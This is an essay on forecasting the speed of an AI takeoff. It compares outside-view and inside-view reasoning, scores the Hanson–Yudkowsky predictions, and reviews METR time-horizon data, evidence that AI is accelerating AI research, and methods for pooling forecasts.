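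Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* (2008) gives Plato, who defends the outside view, some good replies. Plato argues that life must come from death, as waking comes from sleep. His opponent, Phaecrinon, objects that the two processes have different internal workings, and asks why life shouldn't be like a candle, which burns out and stays out. Plato answers that every manager of a late software project also claims that the project is special. Phaecrinon points out that engineers have often predicted how a new machine will behave by calculating from its parts. Plato replies that we trust engineers because their calculations have worked before.

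That is a problem for Yudkowsky, because nobody has a record of correctly predicting AI takeoffs from their causes. Phaecrinon accepts that such reasoning is very uncertain, and says that perhaps neither method works on some problems. Plato speaks last, and points out that even if disputes about causes are easier to settle, two people might agree and both be wrong. Yudkowsky's argument shows that the student experiments don't establish that growth history is a reliable guide, but it doesn't show that his own method is any better.

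### Reference class tennis

When nobody knows which barrel to use, people can choose the one that gives the answer they want, and the result is what Yudkowsky calls reference class tennis. He discusses three classes for self-improving AI:

| Class | Past cases | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|
| New growth modes | Animal brains, humans, farming, industry | The whole economy grows much faster |
| Beliefs that a new world is coming | Religious and other prophecies | Nothing much happens |
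| Changes in what does the designing | The origin of life, and human design after evolution | Progress breaks sharply with the past |

Yudkowsky proposes the last class himself, though mainly to show how easy it is to find a reference class. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that AI belonged to the class that matched the outcome.

All three classes are flawed sources of probabilities. People compiled the first and third by looking for enormous changes, so it isn't surprising that both predict another one. Those two might help estimate how large a change would be if it came, but they can't show how often a promising invention leads to one.

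Even if every past prophecy of a new world has failed, the next one should not be given a probability of zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for such cases, gives it a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failures, or about 1% after a hundred. That figure is only a starting point, and it should rise if the new prediction has much better evidence than the old ones did.

Choosing a reference class doesn't always settle the forecast either. In the comments on the 2010 post, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether aliens would be dangerous. Hanson thought the obvious outside view was to look at previous examples of contact. Yudkowsky asked why he shouldn't instead extrapolate the trend in those examples, with contact becoming more peaceful as technology improved, and conclude that advanced aliens would be extremely peaceful. They could use the same history to reach opposite conclusions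 because they disagreed about which feature of it would continue.

### Hanson's defence

Yudkowsky's larger complaint was that people used the phrase "outside view" to end discussions. In his 2008 post on the growth series, Hanson had warned readers to expect excuses for why the next transition would be an exception. He suggested that people like inside views partly because such views let them show off what they know. Yudkowsky thought this unfairly penalised anyone who brought up the details of AI.

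Hanson replied that he had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments, and had done far more than project one number from past growth. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson didn't usually try to stop the discussion, but maintained that he had in this post. Another commenter defended Hanson, saying that expecting a kind of argument to be weak is different from refusing to listen to it. That seems right, because Hanson was entitled to be sceptical in advance as long as a good enough argument could still change his mind.

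His warning about excuses also has some experimental support. Buehler and colleagues asked students to explain a time they had finished a task later than they predicted, and a time a friend had. Raters judged that the causes students gave for their own lateness were more temporary and more specific to that one task than the causes they gave for a friend's. People tend to treat their own failures as exceptions. But someone working on a truly exceptional case would also call it exceptional, so the claim alone tells us little, and we have to look at the reasons for it.

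Hanson agreed that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. He said that outside views tend to use concepts based on surface features that have proved useful in many settings, while inside views use concepts based on a thing's internal workings and need longer chains of inference. As in their earlier debate, he thought the important question was how well tested those concepts are, and he asked Yudkowsky to look at how others had fared when they used ideas such as "intelligence" and "self-improving".

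Yudkowsky suggested listing the past events without any labels and asking how much they tell us about the new one. That test is worth doing, and so is checking whether a concept has a record of successful forecasts. Neither the outside view nor the inside view passes both easily. Without the label "growth mode", Hanson's series is a short list of doubling times, which doesn't obviously tell us much about software. The inside view's concept of "self-improving" describes the new case better, but has no such record.

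### Kokotajlo's proposal to drop the term

Kokotajlo wrote the AI Impacts page on the tournaments, and at the time he recommended using the outside view far more. Two years later, in *Taboo “Outside View”*, he recommended that people stop using the term. Someone had told him that understanding AI takeoff requires the outside view because nobody has seen one. He thought this was backwards, since the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs to learn from.

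He had noticed people using the name for many other things as well, such as:

- averaging the results of several methods;
- deferring to experts, markets or conventional wisdom;
- distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction;
- starting from a low probability that came from intuition;
- adjusting a forecast to allow for a suspected bias.

He also lists things people call the inside view, and Cotra's well-known model of AI timelines is on both lists. He guesses that only about a fifth of people who say "outside view" are using a reference class.

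Evidence for one of these methods doesn't automatically support the others. Someone who calls AI takeoff too strange to take seriously hasn't counted the outcomes of past cases, as Flyvbjerg did with finished projects. Correcting for bias can be just as loose. A forecaster might lower the probability of a fast takeoff on the grounds that people interested in AI risk are attracted to dramatic stories. But the size of that correction would come from intuition, not from the record of a reference class as in the original research, and the forecaster may have overlooked biases in the other direction.

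Kokotajlo thinks most of these methods are useful in some situations. He asks people to say which one they are using, such as extending a particular trend, deferring to a market or making a wild guess.

One reviewer of Kokotajlo's post disagreed, saying that remembering to take the outside view had often improved their judgement. The reviewer pointed out that people also misuse words such as "truth", and nobody proposes giving those up. They preferred to ask speakers what they meant. Another commenter still finds it helpful to distinguish between reasoning from patterns and reasoning about mechanisms, provided that neither label implies scientific backing. Kokotajlo called the reviewer's milder advice very sensible but stood by his stronger version.

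The milder advice seems enough. "Outside view" is a convenient name for reasoning from past cases or trends, but the name shouldn't make anyone more confident in the conclusion.

### Armstrong on missing variables and human bias

In *The Outside View isn't magic* (2017), the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong treats the outside view as ordinary induction, which offers a way to tell when it is useful. Suppose we have data on many projects, including their budgets, staff numbers, managers' estimates and how long they took. We could fit a statistical model and find that projects usually take longer than their managers expect. Adding that fact to the model would correct the estimates without any argument about which view to take.

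Armstrong therefore thinks the outside view mainly exposes either something missing from a model or a bias in the person using it. People tend to fix incomplete models as they gain experience with a problem. Biases last longer, so an outside check on them remains useful.

His main example is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a government rewards schools for higher test scores, schools may find ways to raise scores without teaching children more. Someone could learn to expect this from a long list of failed targets, but a person who understands the cause can also predict exceptions. For example, a central bank can target a level of national output because no single factory has much to gain by falsifying its small share. With a good enough causal model, we no longer have to argue about which past targets are similar.

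Armstrong doubts that any such model lies behind Hanson's growth modes. The series has so few points that the pattern could be a coincidence, and he thinks farming and industry each have their own local explanation. He asks whether newly discovered documents about the Industrial Revolution would change anyone's view of early farming or of future technology. A commenter said that a large enough discovery would, because changes in how innovations spread, perhaps helped by denser populations, may have caused several of the transitions. This idea comes from Hanson's work. If it is right, growth history is more relevant to AI, and forecasters should ask whether AI systems will spread innovations faster than people do.

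Armstrong is more willing to carry lessons about human bias from one era to another, because people in both eras have the same weaknesses. Forecasters can therefore use the prophecy class more modestly, as a reminder that people are easily drawn to stories about the end of the old world, but they can't use it to tell how fast an AI system will improve.

### Using the research on takeoff

Takeoff as a whole has no record of similar cases, but some of its parts do. Tetlock recommends breaking a hard question into smaller ones and looking for base rates for each. Companies have built many data centres and chip factories, and have introduced new software into many workplaces. Anyone predicting how long these steps will take should check how long they took before.

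Suppose a scenario allows six months to build a data centre and another six for AI researchers to produce a much better system. If similar data centres took 50% longer than planned, the forecaster should expect construction to take nine months and the whole scenario 15 (these figures are invented). The construction record is no reason to lengthen the research stage too. That would require evidence about AI research, such as the estimates of its returns.

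The research also gives forecasters good reason to be less confident in detailed scenarios. In one of the studies by Buehler and colleagues, students were on average 74% sure they would finish an academic task by the time they predicted, but only 37% did. Someone who has worked out a takeoff month by month should allow for a much wider range of dates. The range should usually extend in both directions, because the observers in the last study were too pessimistic.

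The planning fallacy also applies to people preparing for takeoff. An AI company that promises to finish its safety work before training a more powerful system is predicting when it will complete its own project, and so is a government that plans to have new rules in place by then. These projects are much closer to the cases psychologists have studied than takeoff itself is, and both will probably take longer than expected.

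## What AI progress since 2008 says about each way of reasoning

Hanson wanted forecasters to rely on concepts that had already produced successful predictions. Enough time has passed since his debate with Yudkowsky for a small test of this approach, because both men also said a good deal about how AI would develop before any takeoff.

### The 2008 debate, scored

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review from about 15 years after the debate began, goes through the 700 or so pages that the two men produced between 2008 and 2013. The reviewer stuck to this one record to avoid picking out unusually good or bad predictions, and considered only those on which strong evidence had come in. The test was whether someone who believed Hanson would have been much more surprised by events than someone who believed Yudkowsky, or the other way round. Five of the predictions seemed fairly easy to judge:

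| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Who did better, in the reviewer's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge database of facts that people enter by hand, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI or brain emulation come first? | Emulation, by a small margin | AI | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one AI project help the others? | Yes | Not much | Hanson |
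| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | No | Yes | Hanson |

The reviewer concludes that Hanson did a little better, but sees arguments for anything from a draw to a clear win. The score of three to two means little by itself, since one of them had to win at least three of the five questions, and the two questions about sharing are not fully separate. Hanson's lead depends mostly on the question about computing power, where Yudkowsky was badly wrong.

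In 2008 Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. People usually date the rise of deep learning to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program. Its methods were mostly old, but it ran on graphics chips, so it could be far larger than earlier networks. In the comments, the reviewer estimates that between 2012 and 2020 better algorithms made training such networks about 44 times more efficient, while the computation used in a training run grew more than 10,000-fold.

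Some commenters still side with Yudkowsky. One commenter imagines sending either today's chips or the 2017 transformer paper back to 2008, and thinks researchers would have got much further with the paper. Another points out that an ordinary laptop can run a trained language model. The reviewer answers that models small enough for a laptop are much worse than the best ones and can't keep learning. The thought experiment is a fair reminder that chips are no use without ideas, but it doesn't support the claim about the desktop computer.

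It is less clear who was right about sharing. As Hanson predicted, AI developers have converged on similar designs, mostly transformers, so an improvement to transformers helps with speech, images and text. But commenters point out that companies usually train each new language model from scratch. Averaging two trained networks works only if they had the same starting point and early training. So Hanson was right that methods would spread, but Yudkowsky has been closer to the truth about whether systems would share what they learn. The spread of methods probably matters more for takeoff while people do the research, but Yudkowsky's point would matter more if an AI improved itself mainly by learning.

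The reviewer takes the result as support for Hanson's advice to use concepts that have already yielded correct predictions. Hanson had noticed that new technologies tend to start out in many incompatible forms and then settle on one, and from this outside view he correctly expected AI to do the same. But he misjudged Cyc, where he relied on a causal argument that AI systems learn slowly because they start out knowing too little.

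Yudkowsky's best and worst predictions both came from causal reasoning too. He dismissed Cyc by asking what it could still do if somebody replaced every English word in it with a random string. He underrated computing power because he thought humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in their neural algorithms. Cyc already existed when he criticized it, but his argument about computing power concerned a kind of program that nobody had built. Causal reasoning about AI may be more reliable when it stays close to existing programs, though five predictions are too few to prove it.

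None of the five was about takeoff itself. Hanson's mistake about emulations also doesn't refute his forecast of a new growth mode, since he meant it to apply to whatever innovation came next. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* suggests that the slow progress of emulation makes his position less relevant than it was in 2008. That is true of his detailed picture of the future, but the growth series implied nothing about what AI would look like in the 2020s, so AI progress so far can't be evidence for or against it.

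### Yudkowsky's surprise

Yudkowsky later assessed the debate in a discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which the review quotes, saying that reality was "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer". He meant that language models such as GPT-3 had simpler designs, and worked across more subjects, than he had argued to Hanson they would. He recalled pointing out to Hanson that people design cars without a special part of the brain for it.

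The reviewer searched the debate for this argument and couldn't find it. Yudkowsky did make the related claim that a machine able to do biology research as well as people would need a mind that could also learn many other jobs. That is a prediction about how many kinds of work such a system could do, not about how simple its design would be. Hanson, however, expected AI to need a great deal of separately built knowledge and skill, and one commenter thinks his view implied that deep learning couldn't work at all.

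Another commenter thinks Yudkowsky was clearly right that AI would come fairly soon and be very general, and that Hanson was clearly right about the importance of computing power, huge investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. This seems fairer than a single score. It also separates two issues that matter for takeoff. Hanson's points concern who builds powerful AI and how, while Yudkowsky's mostly concern when it arrives and how many things it can do.

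General ability came earlier than Yudkowsky expected. Events went further in the direction he had argued for, but his forecast was still mistaken, and the mistake doesn't clearly favour a sudden takeoff. That ability arrived in a series of products, each useful before the next existed, which is roughly what we would expect from Christiano's argument about slightly worse versions.

AlphaGo Zero is better evidence for sudden jumps. In 2017 this DeepMind program learned to play Go far better than any human without studying human games. Yudkowsky pointed out that it took three days to pass what people had learned over centuries. A commenter on the review adds that it did so without rewriting its own design, so very fast progress may not need recursive self-improvement. Hanson called AlphaGo Zero a very small piece of evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly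 without human knowledge.

So far, the more general systems have supported Hanson on this point. DeepMind's program for the computer game StarCraft II needed human games to start learning, and language models learn from a large fraction of everything people have written. The reviewer declined to say that either man was right. The evidence could still favor Yudkowsky if AI systems come to learn mainly from problems they set themselves.

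Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether AI needed a few deep insights (Yudkowsky suggested about ten) or thousands of small ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described GPT-4 as improving on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways, which sounds like Hanson's view. One commenter objects that the main difference was more computing power, along with the engineering needed to use it, and that somebody would soon match GPT-4 with very simple code. Observers apparently differ on whether the same progress came in large or small pieces.

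### Gold at the mathematics olympiad

The one bet that Yudkowsky and Christiano found in 2021 was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six very hard problems. According to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard in any contest from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests.

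An AI reached gold in the last of the four years. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a Google DeepMind model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points. The programmer Simon Willison noted in a blog post with the same title that OpenAI's model got the same score. Both models failed only on problem 6. Christiano confirmed that he had lost on the gold medal, though his 4% forecast looks better.

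How much credit should Yudkowsky get? If we treat his forecast as exactly 16%, he gave the outcome twice the probability that Christiano did:

0.16 / 0.08 = 2

If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have come out ahead by a factor of only 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1. Christiano at first suggested that observers who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight, but he withdrew the suggestion after a commenter objected that neither of them had spent long on the question. Neither forecast was especially good. Early in 2022, one person reported betting the price on an online prediction market down from 58% to 40%, so some people thought gold was far more likely than either man did.

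Christiano also wrote in advance that losing the bet would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.3. He thought a gold medal would be some evidence that progress depends more on where people put their engineering effort than on gradually making models larger. In the same post, however, he said the bet had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had been working on automated proofs. He also said there was hardly any trend to extend.

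The second comment seems the better guide. His case for a gradual takeoff depends on very large investment in the technology that matters, and mathematics contests had never attracted much. The gold medal is evidence that AI is arriving sooner than he expected and that his error bars were too narrow, but it is weak evidence about what happens after it arrives.

The size of AI's jump at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2024 and 2025 depends on what we measure. In 2024, two specialised DeepMind systems scored 28 points, a silver medal, but experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems needed two to three days of computation. In 2025, a language model read the problems in English and finished within the contest's time limit. The score rose by a quarter in a year, which looks smooth, but the way the systems worked changed much more abruptly.

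The win could also have been less meaningful. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* warned that a gold medal for the specialised system might show nothing new, since brute force might be enough for that year's problems. In 2022, a former juror at a similar contest made the same point about Christiano's bet, estimating that a purpose-built program might have scored 35 on the 2015 paper without being able to attempt its most creative problem. Epoch expected a language model to solve one or two problems if there had been no progress, well below the five that one solved.

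### Whether AI trends stayed smooth

A single contest is a poor test of smoothness, so forecasters have relied more on METR's time horizons. METR gives AI systems software tasks and records how long human experts take to do the same ones. It then fits a curve for the chance that a model succeeds at a task that takes a human time *t*:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here *h* is the model's time horizon and *k* describes how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. Most models are several times faster than people on the tasks they can do.

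AI models' task-completion time horizons have grown roughly exponentially. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fits the models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Up to then, there was no sign that the growth rate rose with ability. Anyone who extended the exponential trend would have predicted horizons well for several years without knowing anything about how language models work.

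The exact pace is less certain. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. This raised the implied growth rate from 4.6-fold a year to 6.9-fold. Two versions of GPT-4 looked 35% and 57% worse on the new tasks, while GPT-5 looked 55% better, which made the trend line steeper.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) rechecked METR's results, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks really take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change how fast they double. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's human testers were better on the harder tasks than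 on the easier ones, which remains untested.

Multiplying task length by a given factor also may not always add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

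If a model series improved at a constant rate, its time horizons would grow quickly through the easy stretch and then seem to slow down. If horizons instead kept doubling at the same pace after that stretch, the underlying ability must have been improving faster than before, so a straight line on METR's chart could be consistent with accelerating ability.

METR warns against reading too much into the figures. Its tasks have clear goals that a computer can score, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that are hard to check. Its human testers knew little about the projects beforehand, so a two-hour task might take someone familiar with the code much less time. METR also considers any horizon measured above 16 hours with these tasks unreliable, and the best models had reached 16 hours by May 2026.

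METR has since tried to extend the measurements with tests that include longer and more open-ended tasks, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models do worse on tasks that require judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

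Both sides can cite AI progress since 2008 as support. Christiano predicted smooth progress in well-funded areas, and progress has been smooth on tasks that a computer can check. But Yudkowsky never predicted that AI would jump in ability at this stage. In 2021 he said he was confident that an AI's abilities would run away once it was well above the level of a scientist like von Neumann, and less sure about anything below that. Smooth progress among weaker systems is consistent with both Yudkowsky's view that such a threshold exists and Christiano's view that it doesn't.

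The evidence should still move us a little toward Christiano, because his view made a smooth record more likely than Yudkowsky's did. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a smooth record since 2021 was 90% likely on Christiano's view and 70% likely on Yudkowsky's. Someone who began undecided between them should now give Christiano's view a probability of about 56%. Another few years of similar data would not add much.

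### Whether AI has speeded up AI research

We should expect a difference when AI starts doing a large share of the research. On METR's older data, horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024. By early 2026 they were growing about tenfold a year, which looks like a bend in the trend. However, this can happen without any help from AI. Companies had begun to spend much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. If that caused the rise, the pace should fall again once they can no longer increase this spending so quickly.

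The most direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic, which let METR examine its data and interview its staff from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main finding that by October the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the true speedup could be between 1.3-fold and 3-fold. On a set of test results that Anthropic uses to track its models, the speedup was 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

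METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the increase in pace. It attributed about 80% of the increase to the use of AI in research, though it was very uncertain about this estimate. If the estimate is right and the pace doubled, the pace would have risen by only about 20% without the use of AI.

The research-feedback equation implies that if λ is 0.6, doubling the pace takes roughly 3.2 times as much research effort (2^(1/0.6)). In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. A 12-fold increase in research effort would have raised the pace about 4.4-fold, well above anything METR found. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

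There are good reasons to be cautious about METR's finding. Anthropic was entitled to remove confidential information from the report and took out most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. The test results may exaggerate the improvement because they cover tasks that are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case part of the doubling is a return to the usual pace.

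Even so, it surprised people who had thought hard about the question. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Extending the old trend would also have missed it. The people who came closest had a causal reason to expect the trend to bend, so this is evidence for the inside view, perhaps the best since 2008.

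But this only supports the claim that AI would speed up research, which Hanson and Christiano never denied. Christiano expects each doubling of AI's abilities to take less time than the last once AI does the work, and a doubled pace fits that very well. It would also fit the early part of a takeoff like Yudkowsky's. To tell the two views apart, we would need to know whether the pace keeps rising, and how steeply, because a company that doubles its speed once and then stays at the new speed is still on an exponential curve.

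The published estimates rise, but they can't settle this. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.5 or more with one model and 1.7 with a later one, before METR estimated 1.9. METR says its figure is higher than the 1.7 because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released, so at least part of that increase comes from better data. thezvi says that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once in 2026 and otherwise continued at its old pace.

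METR found no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hinder continued progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that conclusion, because its understanding of the obstacles changed several times during the work. This leaves open Cunningham and colleagues' question of whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself.

### Naam's evidence from ordinary work

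In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam says forecasters have relied on the wrong kind of data. He compares their curves with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about how their employees use AI. In real research work, he says, the tasks AI can complete are much shorter than METR's chart suggests, and the gap is widening. He attributes the gap to the use of tests that a computer can score, because tasks with a clear right answer leave out much of what makes real work difficult.

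His main example is the length of tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% reliability. Between June and October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than METR's trend or the scenario in *AI 2027* implied.

Four months is a short period, though, and at METR's doubling time of 131 days, horizons should have grown by a factor of about 1.9. One disappointing model, or a change in the kind of work employees handed over, could explain much of the shortfall. The gap between tests and real work is much better supported, since METR's own researchers have found that AI does worse on messier tasks.

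Whether *AI 2027* was too fast or too slow depends on what forecasters measure. thezvi puts the doubled pace at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario's timetable, while Naam's figures put the real work at OpenAI well behind it. The two findings come from different companies and don't contradict each other, since AI could be speeding up progress on tasks with clear answers while its usefulness for open-ended research grows slowly. Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company has published less about everyday use.

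If both are right, AI is making its successors better mainly at work that a computer can check. Whether that leads to a runaway depends on how much of AI research is this kind of work. The useless test designs the models produced for METR suggest that a good part of it isn't. Someone who expects a sudden takeoff can answer that a model might acquire judgement all at once. The data don't rule this out, but they don't give a reason to expect it either.

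### Whether the economy has noticed

World output still grows at about 3% a year and has not yet doubled within four years, let alone one. This does not yet favor either Hanson's view or Yudkowsky's, because Hanson's series implies a few years of rapid change at some point this century, and Yudkowsky expects growth to look ordinary until very late.

Ordinary growth is more awkward for someone who expects both a slow takeoff and very powerful AI within a few years. Suppose output first doubles in a single year in 2030. To pass Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, output would also have to double between the start of 2026 and the end of 2029, growing about 19% a year. If it grew 3% in 2026, growth would have to average about 25% over the other three years. A forecaster who finds that implausible can choose a later date or stop expecting a slow takeoff, and people have done both. Ordinary growth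 figures aren't enough to decide between these revisions.

The revenue of general AI systems might be an earlier sign. Christiano expects it to reach tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. People who expect a fast takeoff think revenue will be much lower at that point, but they seldom give a figure. Christiano therefore assumed that, on the fast view, revenue before takeoff was equally likely to end up at any power of ten between $10 million and $10 trillion.

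That range covers six factors of ten. In 2023 Christiano guessed that revenue would reach about $1 billion that year, which would cover two of the six. Under the fast view, revenue had only a two-thirds chance of getting that high, while under the slow view it was almost certain to, so the odds should move toward a slow takeoff by a factor of 1.5. If revenue reached $100 billion, the factor would be three.

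One critic rejected the whole calculation. He argued that a belief in fast takeoff implies nothing about the sales of today's software, and he didn't accept that Christiano could supply a prediction for the people who hold it. He compared the belief to the law of conservation of energy, which is no weaker for not predicting how quickly a radioactive substance decays. Christiano replied that if ordinary AI transforms the world first, the takeoff is slow by definition, so anyone who expects a fast one must think that ordinary AI's impact will stop short of transforming the world.

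Christiano seems right that the fast view implies a limit, but the size of the update depends entirely on the range he assumed. Someone who had always expected revenue from ordinary AI to level off somewhere between $100 billion and $10 trillion would learn nothing from seeing it reach $1 billion, since both views predicted that. Revenue would start to count as evidence against their view only once it passed $100 billion.

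This is why the two men found so little to bet on. Yudkowsky listed events he thought were more likely under Christiano's view than under his own, including a four-year doubling of the world economy and a single AI model that costs $10 trillion to train. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth before the end of the world, but he thought it would be very hard for Yudkowsky to win before 2045 unless the world was already about to end, which made paying out a problem.

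## How to weigh the two

People have to prepare for takeoff before they can find out which predictions about it were right, so they need a way to decide how much weight to give each kind of evidence. Forecasters have proposed at least four methods, and each suits some problems better than others.

### Base rates and combined models

Kahneman and Tversky's correction starts from a class average and moves a fraction ρ of the way toward the forecaster's own estimate, where ρ measures how well such estimates predict outcomes. To estimate ρ, Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking a publisher how often they could tell which of two new novels would sell more. If the publisher would be right 80% of the time, ρ is 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. If they would be right half the time, ρ is zero.

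This works well for people who make the same kind of forecast repeatedly. Nobody has compared pairs of AI takeoffs, so ρ for takeoff is a guess. Kahneman and Tversky also concede that their method will hardly ever predict an outcome more extreme than any seen before. They argue that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly calling many others exceptional. That is a good answer for a publisher with a hundred books a year, but there may be only one AI takeoff, and whether it will be exceptional is exactly what people disagree about.

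Their rule for the range of a forecast is more useful here. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for a single case should be √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for the class. If ρ is 0.6, the range for the single case is 80% as wide. Even someone who understands AI fairly well should therefore keep most of the spread found in the historical record.

In *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, recommends combining many outside views, weighted by relevance, and then adjusting the result with an inside view if there is a good reason to. He gives the example of choosing a restaurant using three outside views, which are online reviews, a friend's opinion and his own liking for Asian food. Before dinner he tries a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour. Knowing how the fruit works gives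 him an inside-view reason to stop expecting to enjoy the meal, however good the reviews are.

Combining models helps most when they go wrong in different ways, but it can't correct for something they all leave out. Averaging ten records of research done by people won't show what happens when machines do the research, so the forecast then depends almost entirely on the inside-view adjustment.

The weights are another weak point. *Taboo "Outside View"* criticises people who use some outside-view methods and some inside-view ones, then combine the results with intuitive weights. Kokotajlo says this is neither Tetlock's advice nor the lesson of the forecasting tournaments. But Hanson, in *Are Meta Views Outside Views?*, suggests doing one's best with each view and combining the results in some simple way, because it isn't clear that we know much about which topics suit which view. He adds that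 a rule for choosing between them would probably be an outside view too, since it would rest on how the two methods had done on other questions.

Hanson seems right that only a track record could justify a precise weight. The handful of predictions from the 2008 debate is too short a record, so equal weights are a reasonable start. But a forecaster who uses them should show how much the answer changes with other weights.

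### Causes, with and without numbers

Yudkowsky's weak inside view avoids the problem of weights by drawing only qualitative conclusions. Muehlhauser's example shows both how well this can work and where it stops working. For decades, each generation of chips performed serial operations faster than the last, even through several changes of hardware. This trend broke down in about 2004 because the chips used too much power and got too hot. Muehlhauser counts this as a success for a well-informed inside view.

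One reader asked whether anybody had predicted the breakdown, and a researcher working for Muehlhauser checked. He reported in the comments on *Model Combination and Adjustment* that engineers had identified the main cause, leaking electric current, long before it became critical, and had predicted quite accurately when it would. But the industry's plans from 2001 to 2005 still contained clock speeds that turned out to be far too high, though the industry called these targets rather than predictions. The researcher found nobody who had predicted that progress would stall, though he found many warnings that it might.

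So the engineers could use their causal knowledge to predict what was likely to go wrong and roughly when, but not whether someone would find a way around it. Used in the same way, causal reasoning about takeoff can identify a likely obstacle, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, but not a doubling time. A government deciding whether to prepare for a six-month takeoff or a six-year one also needs an estimate of speed.

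The models of research feedback supply numbers, and they work best where a measured quantity doesn't depend on who does the research. As long as the estimates of *r* lie on both sides of 1, the models are mainly useful for showing which measurements matter most.

These proposals are compatible, and a forecaster can use them in order:

1. Choose a question that events could settle, such as whether the pace of AI research will double by a given date.
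2. Choose the reference classes before working out what they imply, then combine them.
3. Answer the same question with a causal model, using measured inputs where they exist.
4. Write down both forecasts, the evidence behind each, and the weights for that question.
5. Decide in advance which observations would change the weights.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. The question is whether the pace of AI research will double within a year of AI starting to do most of it.

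For the outside view, suppose the forecaster uses two reference classes. Past tools for researchers, such as computers, suggest a probability of 0.05, and past accelerations of the whole economy suggest 0.2. The forecaster thinks the research tools are twice as relevant, so the combined figure is (2/3) × 0.05 + (1/3) × 0.2, or 0.1. A causal model of AI research gives 0.6. With equal weights, the average is

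0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35

Now suppose that AI's share of the research rises for a year and the pace stays the same. The inside view had given such a year a probability of 0.3, and the outside view had given it 0.6. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, describe a rule for this situation, which the decision theorist Howard Raiffa published in 1968. They illustrate it with two equally expert racegoers who disagree about whether a horse won yesterday. When they learn that it did, the one who had thought this likely should get more weight in predicting today's race. Each weight changes in proportion to the probability that the person gave to what happened. Here, the inside view's new weight is

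(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 1/3

and if the two views' own forecasts stay fixed, the new average is

(1/3) × 0.6 + (2/3) × 0.1 ≈ 0.27

In practice, the forecasts would probably change too. Someone who reasons from causes might take the quiet year as a sign of a bottleneck and lower their forecast from 0.6 to 0.45, which would bring the average down to about 0.22. Updating both the weights and the forecasts doesn't count the year twice, because the weights depend on how well each view predicted the year, while the forecasts depend on what each view implies about the future once the year is known.

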